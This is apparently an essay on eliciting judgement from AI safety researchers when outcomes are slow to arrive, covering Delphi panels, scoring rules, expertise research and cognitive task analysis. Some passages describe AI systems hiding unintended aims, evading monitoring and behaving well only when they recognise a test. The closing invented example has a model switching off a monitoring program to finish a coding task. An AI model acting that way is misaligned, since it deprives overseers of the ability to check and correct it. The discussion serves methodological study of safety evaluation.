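# Eliciting expert judgement from AI safety researchers when outcomes arrive slowly

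## What is expert elicitation, and what does slow feedback take away from it?

Expert elicitation is a set procedure for getting experts to express what they know or believe as words, diagrams or numbers. Public bodies and companies use it when they must make a decision before the evidence that would settle it exists. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had several hundred experts estimate hundreds of quantities over several years for its NUREG-1150 assessment of five nuclear plants (Lorenz and Fritz, *Scalable Delphi*, 2026). Climate scientists have used expert elicitation to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels.

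Elicitation follows a set procedure, unlike informally asking experts for their opinions. An organiser defines the question, picks people with the right expertise, decides the form of the answers, reviews the evidence with the experts, asks in a way that counters known biases such as overconfidence, and records their reasons. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* lists these steps as common to all the methods it describes.

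Definitions of expert elicitation vary in breadth. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* treats it as a purely quantitative process. *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, by the engineer Granger Morgan, asks for "carefully reasoned judgments" about an uncertain quantity or process, often but not always in the form of probabilities. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, by Knol, Slottje and colleagues (2010), uses the term most broadly, to include definitions, assumptions and causal models. This broad sense suits AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, because much of what its researchers know is not numerical. There is less dispute about the limits of elicitation. Morgan warns against treating it as a cheap replacement for doing the science, and Knol and colleagues regard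 its results as a temporary summary to use until the research has been done.

In AI safety, that research often can't be done in time. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* and concluded that elicitation partly makes up for the weakness of existing tests. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score, can show that an AI system has some capability but not how likely anyone is to do harm with it, so somebody has to judge that likelihood.

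### What one can ask a safety researcher for

Suppose a researcher reads a paper which claims that a new training method stops a model from deceiving its users, and within minutes she suspects that the experiment is flawed. If a colleague asks why, she may give a neat but incomplete reason, because she relied partly on tacit knowledge, which people use in practice but don't readily put into words. An interviewer can draw out this knowledge with cognitive task analysis, a family of interview and observation methods that recover the cues, goals and decisions behind skilled work.

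The same researcher also has a picture of how harm could happen: which failures would have to coincide, what would make them more likely, and where someone could still intervene. Psychologists call this a mental model. Interviews can map it, and an influence diagram can record it, with nodes for uncertain factors, decisions and outcomes, and arrows showing which influence which.

Finally, one can ask the expert how likely the harm is. Organisers usually ask a panel, most often using some version of the Delphi method, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s. The experts give anonymous estimates, see a summary of the panel's answers and reasons, and revise their estimates over further rounds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gets its numbers from a variant called the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts judge how much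 an AI system of a given capability would change each quantity in a model of an attack.

A panel cannot sensibly estimate the chance of a disaster until its members agree on what sequence of events they are estimating, so Jackson and colleagues split risk modelling into building scenarios and then putting probabilities on their steps. The experts' experience with the quantity in the question also matters. In a Dutch study of how *Campylobacter* bacteria spread during chicken processing, described by Knol and colleagues, the experts did not know enough to put values on the model's coefficients, so the organisers asked them about quantities they did know and calculated the coefficients from the answers.

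### How one checks a judgement

Staff at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy often attach forecasts to their grants. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) gives the example of someone who is 70% confident that a grantee will reach a milestone within a year. A year later, the forecaster can check whether the grantee reached it. The answer is the ground truth, meaning the fact or outcome a judgement can be checked against.

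To turn the check into a number, one can use the Brier score, which dates from 1950. It is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

(p − y)²

A forecast of 0.7 scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it does not, and lower scores are better.

Because the gap is squared, a forecaster gets her best expected score only by stating the probability she believes. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. If she believes 0.7 and states 0.7, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and states 0.9, it worsens to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. If the organisers had used the gap without squaring it, she would expect 0.42 for stating 0.7 and only 0.30 for claiming certainty, so the rule would reward her for overclaiming.

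Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that about one in five of the events they give 20% happen. Calibration can only be measured over many forecasts, because a single event either happens or does not. It is also easy to achieve on easy questions. Anyone who gives 50% to each toss of a fair coin will look well calibrated, as Muehlhauser (2019) points out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*. Finding out who forecasts better therefore requires giving people the same questions. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, describe the usual comparison, which averages each forecaster's scores over the same events and favours the forecaster with the lower average.

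All of this assumes that outcomes arrive.

### How long the answer takes

AI safety judgements differ widely in how long they take to check. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) gives an illustrative chain of questions that runs from whether AI will score above 70% on a programming benchmark by 2030 to whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

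| Judgement | When an answer comes | What the answer settles |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system will reach a given benchmark score by a given date | By that date, which may be only months away | The whole question |
| A safety technique that works on current models will still work on stronger ones | When someone builds a stronger model and tests the technique on it, after months or years | The models tested so far, not the ones after them |
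| AI will cause a catastrophe within a given period | At the end of the period, after years or decades, unless the catastrophe comes first | Whether it happened, but hardly whether the stated probability was right |

Feedback on the benchmark forecast may come late, but it is clear when it comes. Long delays can also make forecasts hard to score. Muehlhauser looked for the track record of forecasts that ran ten years or more and found many that nobody could now mark right or wrong. One forecast from 1964 was for "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, but no one can say what would have counted. A 1967 forecast was precise, at about 232 million Americans aged 14 and over by 2000, but the reviewers found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted from age 15.

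Feedback is partial when something happens that bears on the question without settling it, such as a safety technique holding up on the next model or a system nearly causing an accident. Even partial feedback is limited for the catastrophes that most concern the field. Jackson and colleagues note that these catastrophes have not occurred and that near misses are poorly documented.

Some judgements never receive feedback. Karger and colleagues give the example of a policy's effect. If a government did not adopt the policy, nobody will observe what would have followed. Lorenz and Fritz give a less obvious example, the probability that an attacker with certain skills breaks into a certain kind of target. This probability is a rate under stated assumptions, and a single break-in is compatible with a wide range of rates.

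One question can mix these. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, reports that the panel gave at least a 10% probability to catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths, in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk over the next five years. Five years will be enough to see whether such harm occurs, but the estimates assume business as usual. If governments and developers tighten their safeguards in the meantime, that assumption will no longer hold, and it will be hard to say how much five years without such harm should count against the estimates.

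### What a quiet period teaches

As years pass without an AI catastrophe, we learn only very slowly whether the alarmed or the calm researchers are closer to the truth. Suppose one researcher puts the risk at 1% a year and another at 10%, each expecting it to stay constant. The first would give five years without a catastrophe a 95% chance and the second 59%, so five such years would favour the first researcher's estimate by a factor of only about 1.6.

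- Under the 1% figure, five quiet years had probability 0.99⁵ = 0.95.
- Under the 10% figure, they had probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59.

The evidence favours the lower figure by 0.95 to 0.59, or only 1.6 to 1. An onlooker who treats the two figures as rival hypotheses should update by this ratio. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends this Bayesian approach for elicited probabilities in general, treating them as degrees of belief and revising them as evidence comes in. An onlooker who began with even odds would now give the lower figure a 62% probability, while one who began at ten to one for the higher figure would still favour it by about six to one.

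After twenty quiet years the probabilities are 0.82 and 0.12, a ratio of 6.7. Reaching 20 to 1 takes more than thirty years. If the two researchers had said 0.1% and 1%, also a tenfold disagreement, the ratio after five quiet years would be 1.05 to 1 in favour of the lower figure, and it would take about 330 years to reach 20 to 1.

Assuming a constant yearly risk also makes the method look better than it is. Many people who worry about AI expect the danger to grow as systems become more capable. If the second researcher's 10% applies only once systems pass some level of ability, the quiet years before that point are no evidence against her estimate.

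Asking more questions would help, up to a point. If eighteen independent risks each had a 10% chance of occurring, there would be a 15% chance that none did, so seeing none of them occur would be fairly informative. But AI risks are unlikely to be that independent. Jackson and colleagues observe that a model's capabilities tend to improve together, which gives separate dangers a common cause.

### The two losses

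When feedback is this weak, experts cannot learn from their errors. Karger and colleagues call rapid feedback on accuracy a prerequisite for learning, and it is also one of the conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained and can adjust. A researcher who has been saying 10% a year for five years has received one piece of evidence, worth 1.6 to 1, and can reasonably leave her forecast unchanged. Karger and colleagues also cite earlier work by their co-author Philip Tetlock, in which forecasters who had to wait for feedback made stronger forecasts that relied more on theory. The effect was largest among those he calls hedgehogs, who tend to interpret events through one big idea. Slow feedback may therefore make judgements worse as well as leave them uncorrected.

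Slow feedback affects some of a researcher's judgements more than others. If she suspects that an experiment is flawed, she can find out within weeks if someone reruns it properly. She may have had hundreds of such corrections and become very good at judging experiments, but she has had none for her estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. Her skill at judging experiments is weak evidence that those estimates are good.

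Slow feedback also leaves people who rely on experts unable to tell which ones to believe. Comparing experts' average scores requires outcomes, which hardly anyone has collected for long-range forecasts. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent long-range forecasting studies had ever gone back to check how accurate the forecasts were. The best evidence on who forecasts well comes from tournaments such as Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, where most questions ran for one to six months.

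A score on one rare event can also mislead. Over five years, the two researchers' yearly figures become forecasts of 5% and 41%. If nothing happens, their Brier scores are about 0.002 and 0.17, and the first researcher looks far better. But if the second is right and the true risk is 10% a year, there is still a 59% chance that nothing happens in five years and the first researcher gets the better score. A proper scoring rule rewards the better forecaster on average over many events, and there is no such series of AI catastrophes.

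People draw opposite conclusions from this. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues against basing policy on these estimates, though it grants that concrete evidence may come too late. Jackson and colleagues accept that nobody can show a risk model to be valid without testing it against outcomes. They still want such models, because waiting for the outcomes would defeat the purpose, and they propose weaker checks in the meantime, such as whether the result changes a lot when one input changes a little.

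So far, argument alone has not been an adequate substitute for the missing outcomes. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts debated the chances of various catastrophes with superforecasters, people selected for their outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others.

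## How do experts differ from novices, and when does the difference make their judgement better?

Psychologists studying how experts differ from novices began with chess, because players' win-loss records show who is better. Adriaan de Groot found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players do, but consider better ones.

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) studied what players of different skill see on the board. They showed a master, a good amateur and a beginner positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, for five seconds each. The players then rebuilt each position from memory. On the first attempt, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When Chase and Simon put the pieces on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had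 done on real positions.

Chase and Simon argued that the master saw familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and did not simply have a better memory. People can hold only about five items in short-term memory, but if each item is a group of four or five pieces, five items cover most of the board. Remembering particular games made little difference. The master recognised four of nine further positions, and he got 83% of the pieces right on those and 79% on the others.

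Three players are a very small sample, and in later experiments strong players usually kept a small advantage even on random boards. Their advantage on real positions was much larger.

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight physics PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to group 24 textbook mechanics problems by how they would solve them. Both sets of students made between eight and nine categories on average. The undergraduates grouped problems that looked alike. For example, all eight paired two problems about rotating discs. The PhD students grouped problems that the same law of physics solves, such as the conservation of energy, even when the objects and the wording had nothing in common. They also took longer, about 45 seconds per problem compared with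 30, so experts are not always quicker.

A second study varied how the problems looked independently of the physical law needed to solve them. One student who had taken a single mechanics course grouped these new problems entirely by appearance. He labelled two of them "Conservation of Energy" because they mentioned energy, though solving them requires conservation of momentum. A physics professor grouped all but one of the 20 problems by the intended law. Beginners may vary more than these studies suggest. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh repeated the sorting task with three whole classes and reported findings that contrast with the original ones.

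Experts also respond to cues they cannot name. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but who at first could not explain how. Fire commanders usually thought of a single plan and ran through it in their heads to see where it would go wrong, which takes a good mental model of how fire spreads and buildings fail. Experts also notice when a case is unusual. Some physicians, for example, realise that a patient fits no familiar diagnosis and start deliberately searching for the right one.

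An experienced AI safety researcher plausibly has all of these abilities. For example, she might notice that a paper about deception and another about dangerous knowledge lack the same control experiment, while a newcomer may see only that their topics differ.

### Knowing a lot and predicting badly

Someone can have rich, well-organised knowledge and still predict no better than an outsider. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler therefore include superior, reproducible performance in their definition of expertise, and warn against judging expertise by the type of reasoning a person uses.

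Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that researchers had paid too little attention to the tasks experts face. In his review, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and insurance analysts performed well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly, though they too had years of experience. Nurses, physicians and auditors were good at some of their tasks and bad at others. The successful experts tended to have plenty of practice and good feedback, and to judge things that had predictable outcomes and stayed the same while being judged.

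Psychologists disagreed about experts partly because they had studied different fields. Shanteau pointed out that those who studied decisions had mostly looked at fields like clinical psychology, while those who studied thinking had mostly looked at fields like physics.

Experts in the less predictable fields may know which cues matter but apply that knowledge inconsistently. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg built a formula to predict that clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians. The formulas used no extra information about the patients, but they gave the same answer whenever the test results were the same, which people often fail to do.

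The best-known evidence that experts forecast badly comes from Tetlock's long study of political forecasting, published in 2005. The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years in their field. They gave probabilities for three possible outcomes, such as a rise, a fall or no change. Discrimination means giving high probabilities to outcomes that happen and low ones to outcomes that don't. Someone who knows nothing will lack discrimination but can still be calibrated by giving each outcome 33%.

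According to *Expert Political Judgment*, an online summary of the study, the experts barely outperformed this know-nothing rule. They beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but experts with more years of experience did no better than those with fewer. Kahneman and Klein add that the experts were no better at long-range forecasts than untrained people who read newspapers. Some knowledge of politics seems to help, but knowing more than a newspaper reader seems to add little.

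Kahneman and Klein conclude that large historical developments are too complex to forecast. They ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. But the experts did slightly better than they would have by assigning equal odds to every outcome, which suggests that the available cues were weakly predictive.

The economics site Econlib (2005) objects that Tetlock made experts look bad by leaving out questions they would have found dumb, which excluded the matters on which a field has reached a solid consensus. On this view, he showed that experts are overconfident about controversial questions but did not test them on their field's core findings. The objection is fair, but it gives little reason to trust AI safety researchers' probabilities, because people mostly ask them about matters the field has not settled.

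### When to trust an expert's intuition

Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, and Klein much of his studying experts whose intuition works. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both accepted the view of Herbert Simon, who worked on the chess study, that intuition is simply recognition. A cue in the situation brings back something the expert has stored in memory.

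If that is right, an expert's intuition is trustworthy only if the environment contains valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. The expert must also have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning building probably gives early signs that it will collapse, and an experienced commander has seen many fires. A stock trader may have just as much practice, but if public information could predict a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it.

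Cues can be valid without making the outcome certain. A good poker player loses many hands but makes money over time. Experience does not help much when a case differs from those the expert learned on. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper who did not expect its structural supports to have lost their heat shielding.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to the quality of their judgement, because intuitions feel the same whether or not they come from skill. People become confident when their evidence is consistent, even if there is little of it and it is repetitive. A safety researcher who has read ten essays making the same argument may feel surer than one who has run a single good experiment.

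Feedback can also be plentiful and teach the wrong lesson. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a physician in early twentieth-century New York who was famous for spotting typhoid early. He felt each patient's tongue and predicted typhoid, and he was always right because he was spreading the disease with his hands. Hogarth calls a learning environment kind when feedback is accurate and plentiful, and wicked when it is poor, misleading or missing.

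Hogarth and colleagues compare the setting in which people learn with the setting in which they use what they learned. A manager who hires only applicants who score well on a test never finds out how the rejected ones would have performed, so she cannot learn how good the test is. Hiring more people in the same way would not help, because she would still see only how high scorers perform.

### Four tasks of a safety researcher

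A researcher may be skilled at one task but not at another. Kahneman and Klein call this pattern fractionated expertise and consider it normal. Weather forecasters, for instance, are better at predicting temperature than hail.

**Debugging a training run.** In a training run, software adjusts a model's internal numbers to fit data. Suppose the error suddenly climbs when it should be falling. A researcher who suspects a bad batch of data can remove it and restart from a saved copy, and she may know within hours whether she was right. On small models, she can do this hundreds of times a year. Both conditions hold well here, so her hunches deserve a good deal of trust.

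An engineer's judgements deserve less trust where her feedback has gaps. A bug that makes a model slightly worse without stopping the run may never be found, so she learns only from the bugs somebody notices. Very large runs are expensive and rare, so she gets little practice with failures that occur only there. Projects also differ from one another. The blog Commoncog notes that software engineers learn rules of thumb for estimating how long a feature will take, but every feature is still different.

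Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by what happens inside it. Those who often check whether results are artefacts can learn good cues for recognising them. Suppose a researcher reports a pattern of internal activity that tracks whether a statement is true. The result would be an artefact if the method finds such patterns in almost anything. A colleague can check by applying the method to a model with random internal numbers, or by altering the pattern and seeing whether the model's answers change as predicted.

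Her feedback is less complete than in debugging, though. If the pattern also appears in the random model, she has strong evidence of an artefact, but if it does not, other artefacts remain possible, because nobody has a verified account of what a large model computes. People may also be less inclined to recheck results that look convincing, which would leave her in the same position as the personnel manager. If she keeps adjusting her method until the pattern she expects appears, she will confirm her hunches much as the typhoid physician did.

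Researchers can partly fix this. Hogarth and colleagues recommend building kind environments, for example through simulation. An organiser could build small models whose inner workings are known, mix real findings about them with artefacts, and have researchers guess which are real before seeing the answers. How well this skill carried over to large models would depend on how closely they resemble the small ones.

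A method scales if it keeps working as models become larger and more capable. Researchers can get decent practice at predicting this with existing models by trying a method on small ones, predicting the result on a bigger one and checking. For models beyond the existing range, they have to predict outside the data they learned from, which Hogarth and colleagues class as a wicked problem.

An AI safety researcher also gets few chances to learn from outcomes. If a new generation of models arrives once a year, she sees only ten outcomes in ten years, each from models trained somewhat differently. A more capable model may also recognise a test and behave well only for that reason, so a safety method could seem to be working better just when it has stopped working.

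Experts in other fields also seem to have little advantage over some lay people in predicting experiments. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* discusses a study in which lay people who could answer a simple question, or who did well on similar problems, predicted results as well as academics did. Knowledge of machine learning may help prediction more than knowledge of psychology or economics does, but a researcher's seniority alone is weak evidence that she can tell which methods will scale.

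Estimating the chance of loss of control means judging how likely people are to lose the ability to correct or shut down AI systems that act against their wishes. Such a catastrophe may have reliable early signs, but none has happened yet, so nobody has had the chance to learn which signs matter. Researchers can learn something from smaller failures about how systems misbehave, but much less about how often misbehaviour would grow into an irreversible disaster.

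Kahneman and Klein's conditions are about intuition, but they also matter for these estimates, which researchers reach by argument. Argument helps because other people can check its steps. But when someone has weighed a dozen considerations, they usually settle on 10% rather than 2% by intuition, and they have had no feedback on that intuition.

### Can anyone be an expert on something that has never happened?

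A safety researcher may know a lot about some of the steps that would lead to an AI catastrophe, even though one has never happened. Similarly, an engineer can tell that a new bridge design will fall down before anyone builds it, because she knows how steel behaves under load. Some people conclude that nobody can be an expert on an AI catastrophe, but if the lack of a precedent ruled out expertise, it would rule out the engineer's too.

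How much this helps depends on the steps she does not know. Take one path to loss of control, with invented numbers:

- A system acquires an aim its developers did not intend: 50%.
- If so, it hides the aim during testing: 20%.
- If so, monitoring misses what it does next: 10%.
- If so, people cannot regain control: somewhere between 1% and 90%.

The probabilities of the first three steps multiply to 1%, and the probability of the whole path is between 0.01% and 0.9%. That ninetyfold range comes entirely from the last step. Good knowledge of the other steps doesn't narrow the range, but it does show that this path can't be more than 1% likely. Other paths would add to the total probability.

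The ceiling is only as reliable as the figures used to calculate it, and each figure must describe the right situation. The 10% must be how often monitoring misses a system that is already hiding something. If the researcher learned that figure by monitoring ordinary systems, her experience may be as poor a guide as the firefighters' was in the damaged skyscraper. If the true figure is 80%, the ceiling rises from 1% to 8%.

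So the reply works for the steps that someone has been able to practise, and different people will often have practised different steps. Kahneman and Klein observe that structural engineers tend to know when a question needs a chemical engineer. They think clear feedback and direct consequences for error help professionals recognise the limits of their expertise. A researcher who has spent ten years on monitoring may have earned trust on the third step, but she has had no more practice than anyone else at judging whether people could regain control.

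## How does cognitive task analysis draw out what experts do not say?

An experienced researcher who is asked how she decides whether to believe a result may say that she checks the controls, the sample size and whether the conclusion follows from the data. A student who had read a methods textbook could give the same answer. The answer is true, but it leaves out whatever she notices that the student would miss.

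One reason for such thin answers is that practice makes skills automatic. An experienced driver changes gear without thinking and so has little to report. Research by Richard Clark, David Feldon and colleagues, much of it on surgeons, is often quoted as showing that experts omit up to 70% of the steps and decisions when they describe a procedure from memory. The figure is rough because many of these studies involved only a few experts.

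People also give reasons that sound right but did not affect their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by picked the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

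Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain a choice by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an onlooker would, rather than by looking back at what went on in their minds. In another of their experiments, students read an excerpt from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the excerpt, but 86% of those who had read it said it had added to the effect. Students who had not read it gave much the same answer when they predicted its effect.

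A safety researcher could also be mistaken about why she distrusts a paper. She may sincerely say that the sample was too small when her actual reason is that the paper comes from a rival company.

These experiments don't show that people can never report their thinking correctly. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they were no better than their subjects at predicting what would matter. They also concede that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and they leave open whether people would do better if interrupted mid-thought.

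### Thinking aloud

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that a report's accuracy depends on what the interviewer asks and when. In their model, people can report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory. If they never attended to something, such as the position of the stockings, they have no memory of it and will guess if asked.

*How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) argues that the best way to learn how someone thinks is to have them say whatever goes through their mind while they work, rather than describe or explain their thinking. A researcher thinking aloud while reading a paper might say, "They only ran it once. Where's the comparison?" If the interviewer asks her to justify each remark, she has to think about things she would otherwise have ignored, which can change how she reads the paper.

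What people report while doing a task can match their behaviour very closely. Ericsson and Simon cite a card-sorting experiment in which people stated the rule they were following on each trial. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, they put the card where they had said they would.

People describe their thinking better during a task than afterwards. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) tested both kinds of report on decisions and found that people who thought aloud generally said more and gave more insight into the steps leading to the decision. Other psychologists found that people who reported after a task forgot or made up a lot, in every task they tested.

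Thinking aloud has a serious gap, because people tend not to mention information that leads them straight to recognising what to do. Psychologists have seen this even in chess grandmasters. The more someone practises a task, the fewer intermediate steps they report. If expert intuition is recognition, as Simon believed, thinking aloud misses much of it. A recording might show that a researcher stopped at the third graph in a paper, but not what about the graph made her stop.

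Observation is also impractical for rare events. An observer could sit next to a safety researcher for months before seeing her decide whether to object to a model's release. Cognitive task analysis therefore relies mostly on interviews about past events, with questions designed to reduce the problems of looking back.

### The critical decision method

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the best-known of these interviews, the critical decision method. In *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, Militello (2026) recalls using it in the 1990s with fighter pilots, critical care nurses and people who were good at getting stains out of laundry. *Cognitive Task Analysis* (Brown, Power and Gore, 2024) sets out the procedure, in which the interviewer spends up to two hours on a single incident and goes over it four times.

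The interviewer first helps the expert choose a hard incident in which she made the decisions herself and her actions affected the outcome. In one study, for example, the interviewer asked emergency commanders for an incident in which they had struggled to decide. The interviewer then lets the expert tell the story from start to finish, interrupting only if she drifts off the subject. At the end, the interviewer asks whether anything relevant happened before the story began or after it ended.

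Next, the interviewer tells the story back to the expert, after saying that he has probably made mistakes and would like her to correct them. Together they draw a timeline and mark the turning points. The interviewer of the emergency commanders found it helpful to ask which scenes a Hollywood film about the incident would need.

They then go through the story again, stopping at each turning point. This is where the interviewer tries to recover what the expert would not have thought to mention. Typical questions include:

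- What were you looking at, and which information mattered most?
- How did you know that you could trust it?
- What were you trying to achieve, and did any of your goals conflict?
- What else did you consider doing, and why didn't you do it?
- Did the situation remind you of an earlier one?

Finally, the interviewer asks what might have gone differently. In a study of doctors who decide whether to admit patients to intensive care, the interviewer asked what a novice would have done, what the doctors would change with hindsight, and what advice they would give a colleague facing a similar case. The doctors often remembered mistakes that less experienced colleagues had made. They also suggested changes to the hospital, such as having other departments routinely ask patients what they would want.

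By Ericsson and Simon's standards, the critical decision method is partly good practice and partly bad. They warn against asking people how they generally do something, because the answer will be a summary that may match no particular occasion. The method avoids this by sticking to one incident. But the interview may take place months later, when the expert has forgotten much of what she was thinking and may fill in the gaps.

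Answers to the "what if" questions are the most doubtful. Ericsson and Simon point out that they can never come from memory, because the person was never in the hypothetical situation. A doctor can remember a mistake she saw a junior colleague make, but when she says what she would have done had the patient been younger, she is offering a theory about herself, and an analyst should record it as a theory.

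Specific answers deserve more weight than vague ones. Ericsson and Simon give the example of someone who has solved a problem and says she broke it into smaller goals. She could easily say this without remembering anything. If she immediately names the goals, and they fit with other evidence of how she solved the problem, she probably remembers them.

### Applied cognitive task analysis

Interviewers need a lot of practice to use the critical decision method well. Beginners have trouble getting a suitable incident from the expert and often end up with a jumbled account. The US Navy wanted something its instructors could use, so Militello led a two-and-a-half-year project to produce a simpler set of interviews. She and Robert Hutton published the result in 1998 as applied cognitive task analysis. It has three parts, which interviewers can use together or separately.

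The task diagram gives the interviewer an overview. He asks the expert to break the task into three to six steps and say which ones require difficult thinking. This usually takes no more than 20 minutes. A safety researcher might divide reviewing a paper into reading the claim, checking the experiment, looking for other explanations and deciding how much to believe. If she says that looking for other explanations is the hard part, the interviewer knows to concentrate there.

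The knowledge audit collects short examples of expertise instead of one long story. Militello and Hutton based its questions on things experts are known to do well, such as predicting how a situation will develop or noticing what others miss. To find out about anomalies, the interviewer asks for a time when the expert knew something was wrong. The interviewer also asks for a time when the expert's judgement conflicted with what the equipment indicated, which could easily happen to someone who tests AI models. After each example, the interviewer asks which cues the expert used and why a less experienced person would find it difficult.

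In the simulation interview, the interviewer gives the expert a scenario to work through, which may be as simple as a few pages of text. She then names the main events and, for each one, explains what she thought was going on, what led her to think so, what she did and what mistakes a novice might make. She doesn't have to remember an old incident, and the interviewer can give the same scenario to several people.

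The analyst can then combine the answers into a cognitive demands table, which lists the difficult parts of the task, why they are difficult, common errors, and the cues and strategies experts use. Brown and colleagues reproduce one from a study of senior managers who had led changes across several countries. One difficulty was picking out the relevant cues. Less capable managers missed them or reacted too slowly, while experts considered several hypotheses and watched other people to help interpret what was happening.

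### Do the interviews work?

Militello cites research in which people described an incident the same way three and five months after the first interview. This is only weak evidence that the accounts are accurate, since people can also repeat a false memory consistently. A study of nurses provides better evidence. Nurses who had not taken part in the interviews judged the findings accurate, useful and specific, and the findings included aspects of nursing expertise missing from the existing training materials.

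Militello and Hutton tested their method with psychology graduate students who had never done a cognitive task analysis. After a six-hour workshop, 12 students interviewed firefighters and 11 interviewed naval electronic warfare technicians. Cognitive psychologists and experts in those jobs then rated the students' material without knowing which interview group each student had been in. Militello reports that the students obtained accurate and relevant information about how the firefighters and technicians thought and turned it into training materials. In her summary, she does not say how much better the students did than people using ordinary interviews, so the trial is mainly evidence that beginners can learn the method quickly.

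The strongest evidence comes from training. Brown and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Tofel-Grehl and Feldon (2013), which combined 20 studies of training based on cognitive task analysis. The average effect was large, with a Hedges' g (the difference between two groups in standard deviations) of 0.871. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with this training would do better than about 81% of people taught in other ways. However, the effect varied a lot with the type of analysis and the setting, and 20 studies are not many.

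If trainees perform better after learning an expert's cues, the cues were probably worth learning, but this test requires a way to measure performance. *Cognitive task analysis*, a wiki page from the research centre LearnLab, mentions a study in which novices learned to tell male day-old chicks from female ones. After a short lesson based on a close analysis of the task, they did nearly as well as experts. The trainers could check the sex of every chick, but nobody can check in this way whether training has improved someone's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

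### The nearest real study

A search found no published cognitive task analysis of AI safety researchers. Some researchers have written essays about how they choose projects or judge results, and these could help an interviewer prepare. The essays are not task analyses, because the writers explain how they decide without anyone asking them what they were looking at when they did.

For *Exploring Cognition and Proficiency in Cybersecurity Incident Response*, Schuster, Fausett and colleagues (2024) spent about three hours interviewing an investigator with 16 years of experience in cybersecurity, who works out what happened after an attack on a large technology company. Like a safety researcher studying a model that may be hiding something, the investigator must draw conclusions from incomplete evidence. For instance, records often show that two computers communicated, but not what they sent.

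The investigator described needing a "gut instinct" for whether a closer look was worthwhile, because it is easy to spend a year taking apart a piece of malicious software for no reason. One cue that informed this instinct, the investigator explained, was whether the attack had affected an ordinary employee's laptop or the chief financial officer's. The investigator suggested that novices may instead be inclined to investigate everything.

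Much of the interview was more general than this, covering broad questions about expertise. The investigator could probably have given several of the lessons, such as the importance of understanding how systems work, without a special method. The researchers also interviewed only one person, whom the company's managers had picked. For confidentiality, they made no audio recording, so four people took notes and compared them afterwards.

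Schuster and colleagues note that cybersecurity is a secretive industry whose experts have little time to spare. They quote an estimate from aviation that four hours of data collection could cost between $2,400 and $16,400. AI companies would probably present similar obstacles. An interviewer asking why a researcher had objected to a model's release might also need to see confidential test results to check her account.

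### An invented interview

In this invented example, a company tests whether its new model will switch off a monitoring program to finish a coding task faster. The previous model did so in 36 of 400 tests, but the new one does so in only 2, so the team concludes that the new model is safer. One researcher suspects that it behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. She persuades the team to repeat the test with tasks copied from the company's real work, and this time the model switches off the monitor in 31 of 400.

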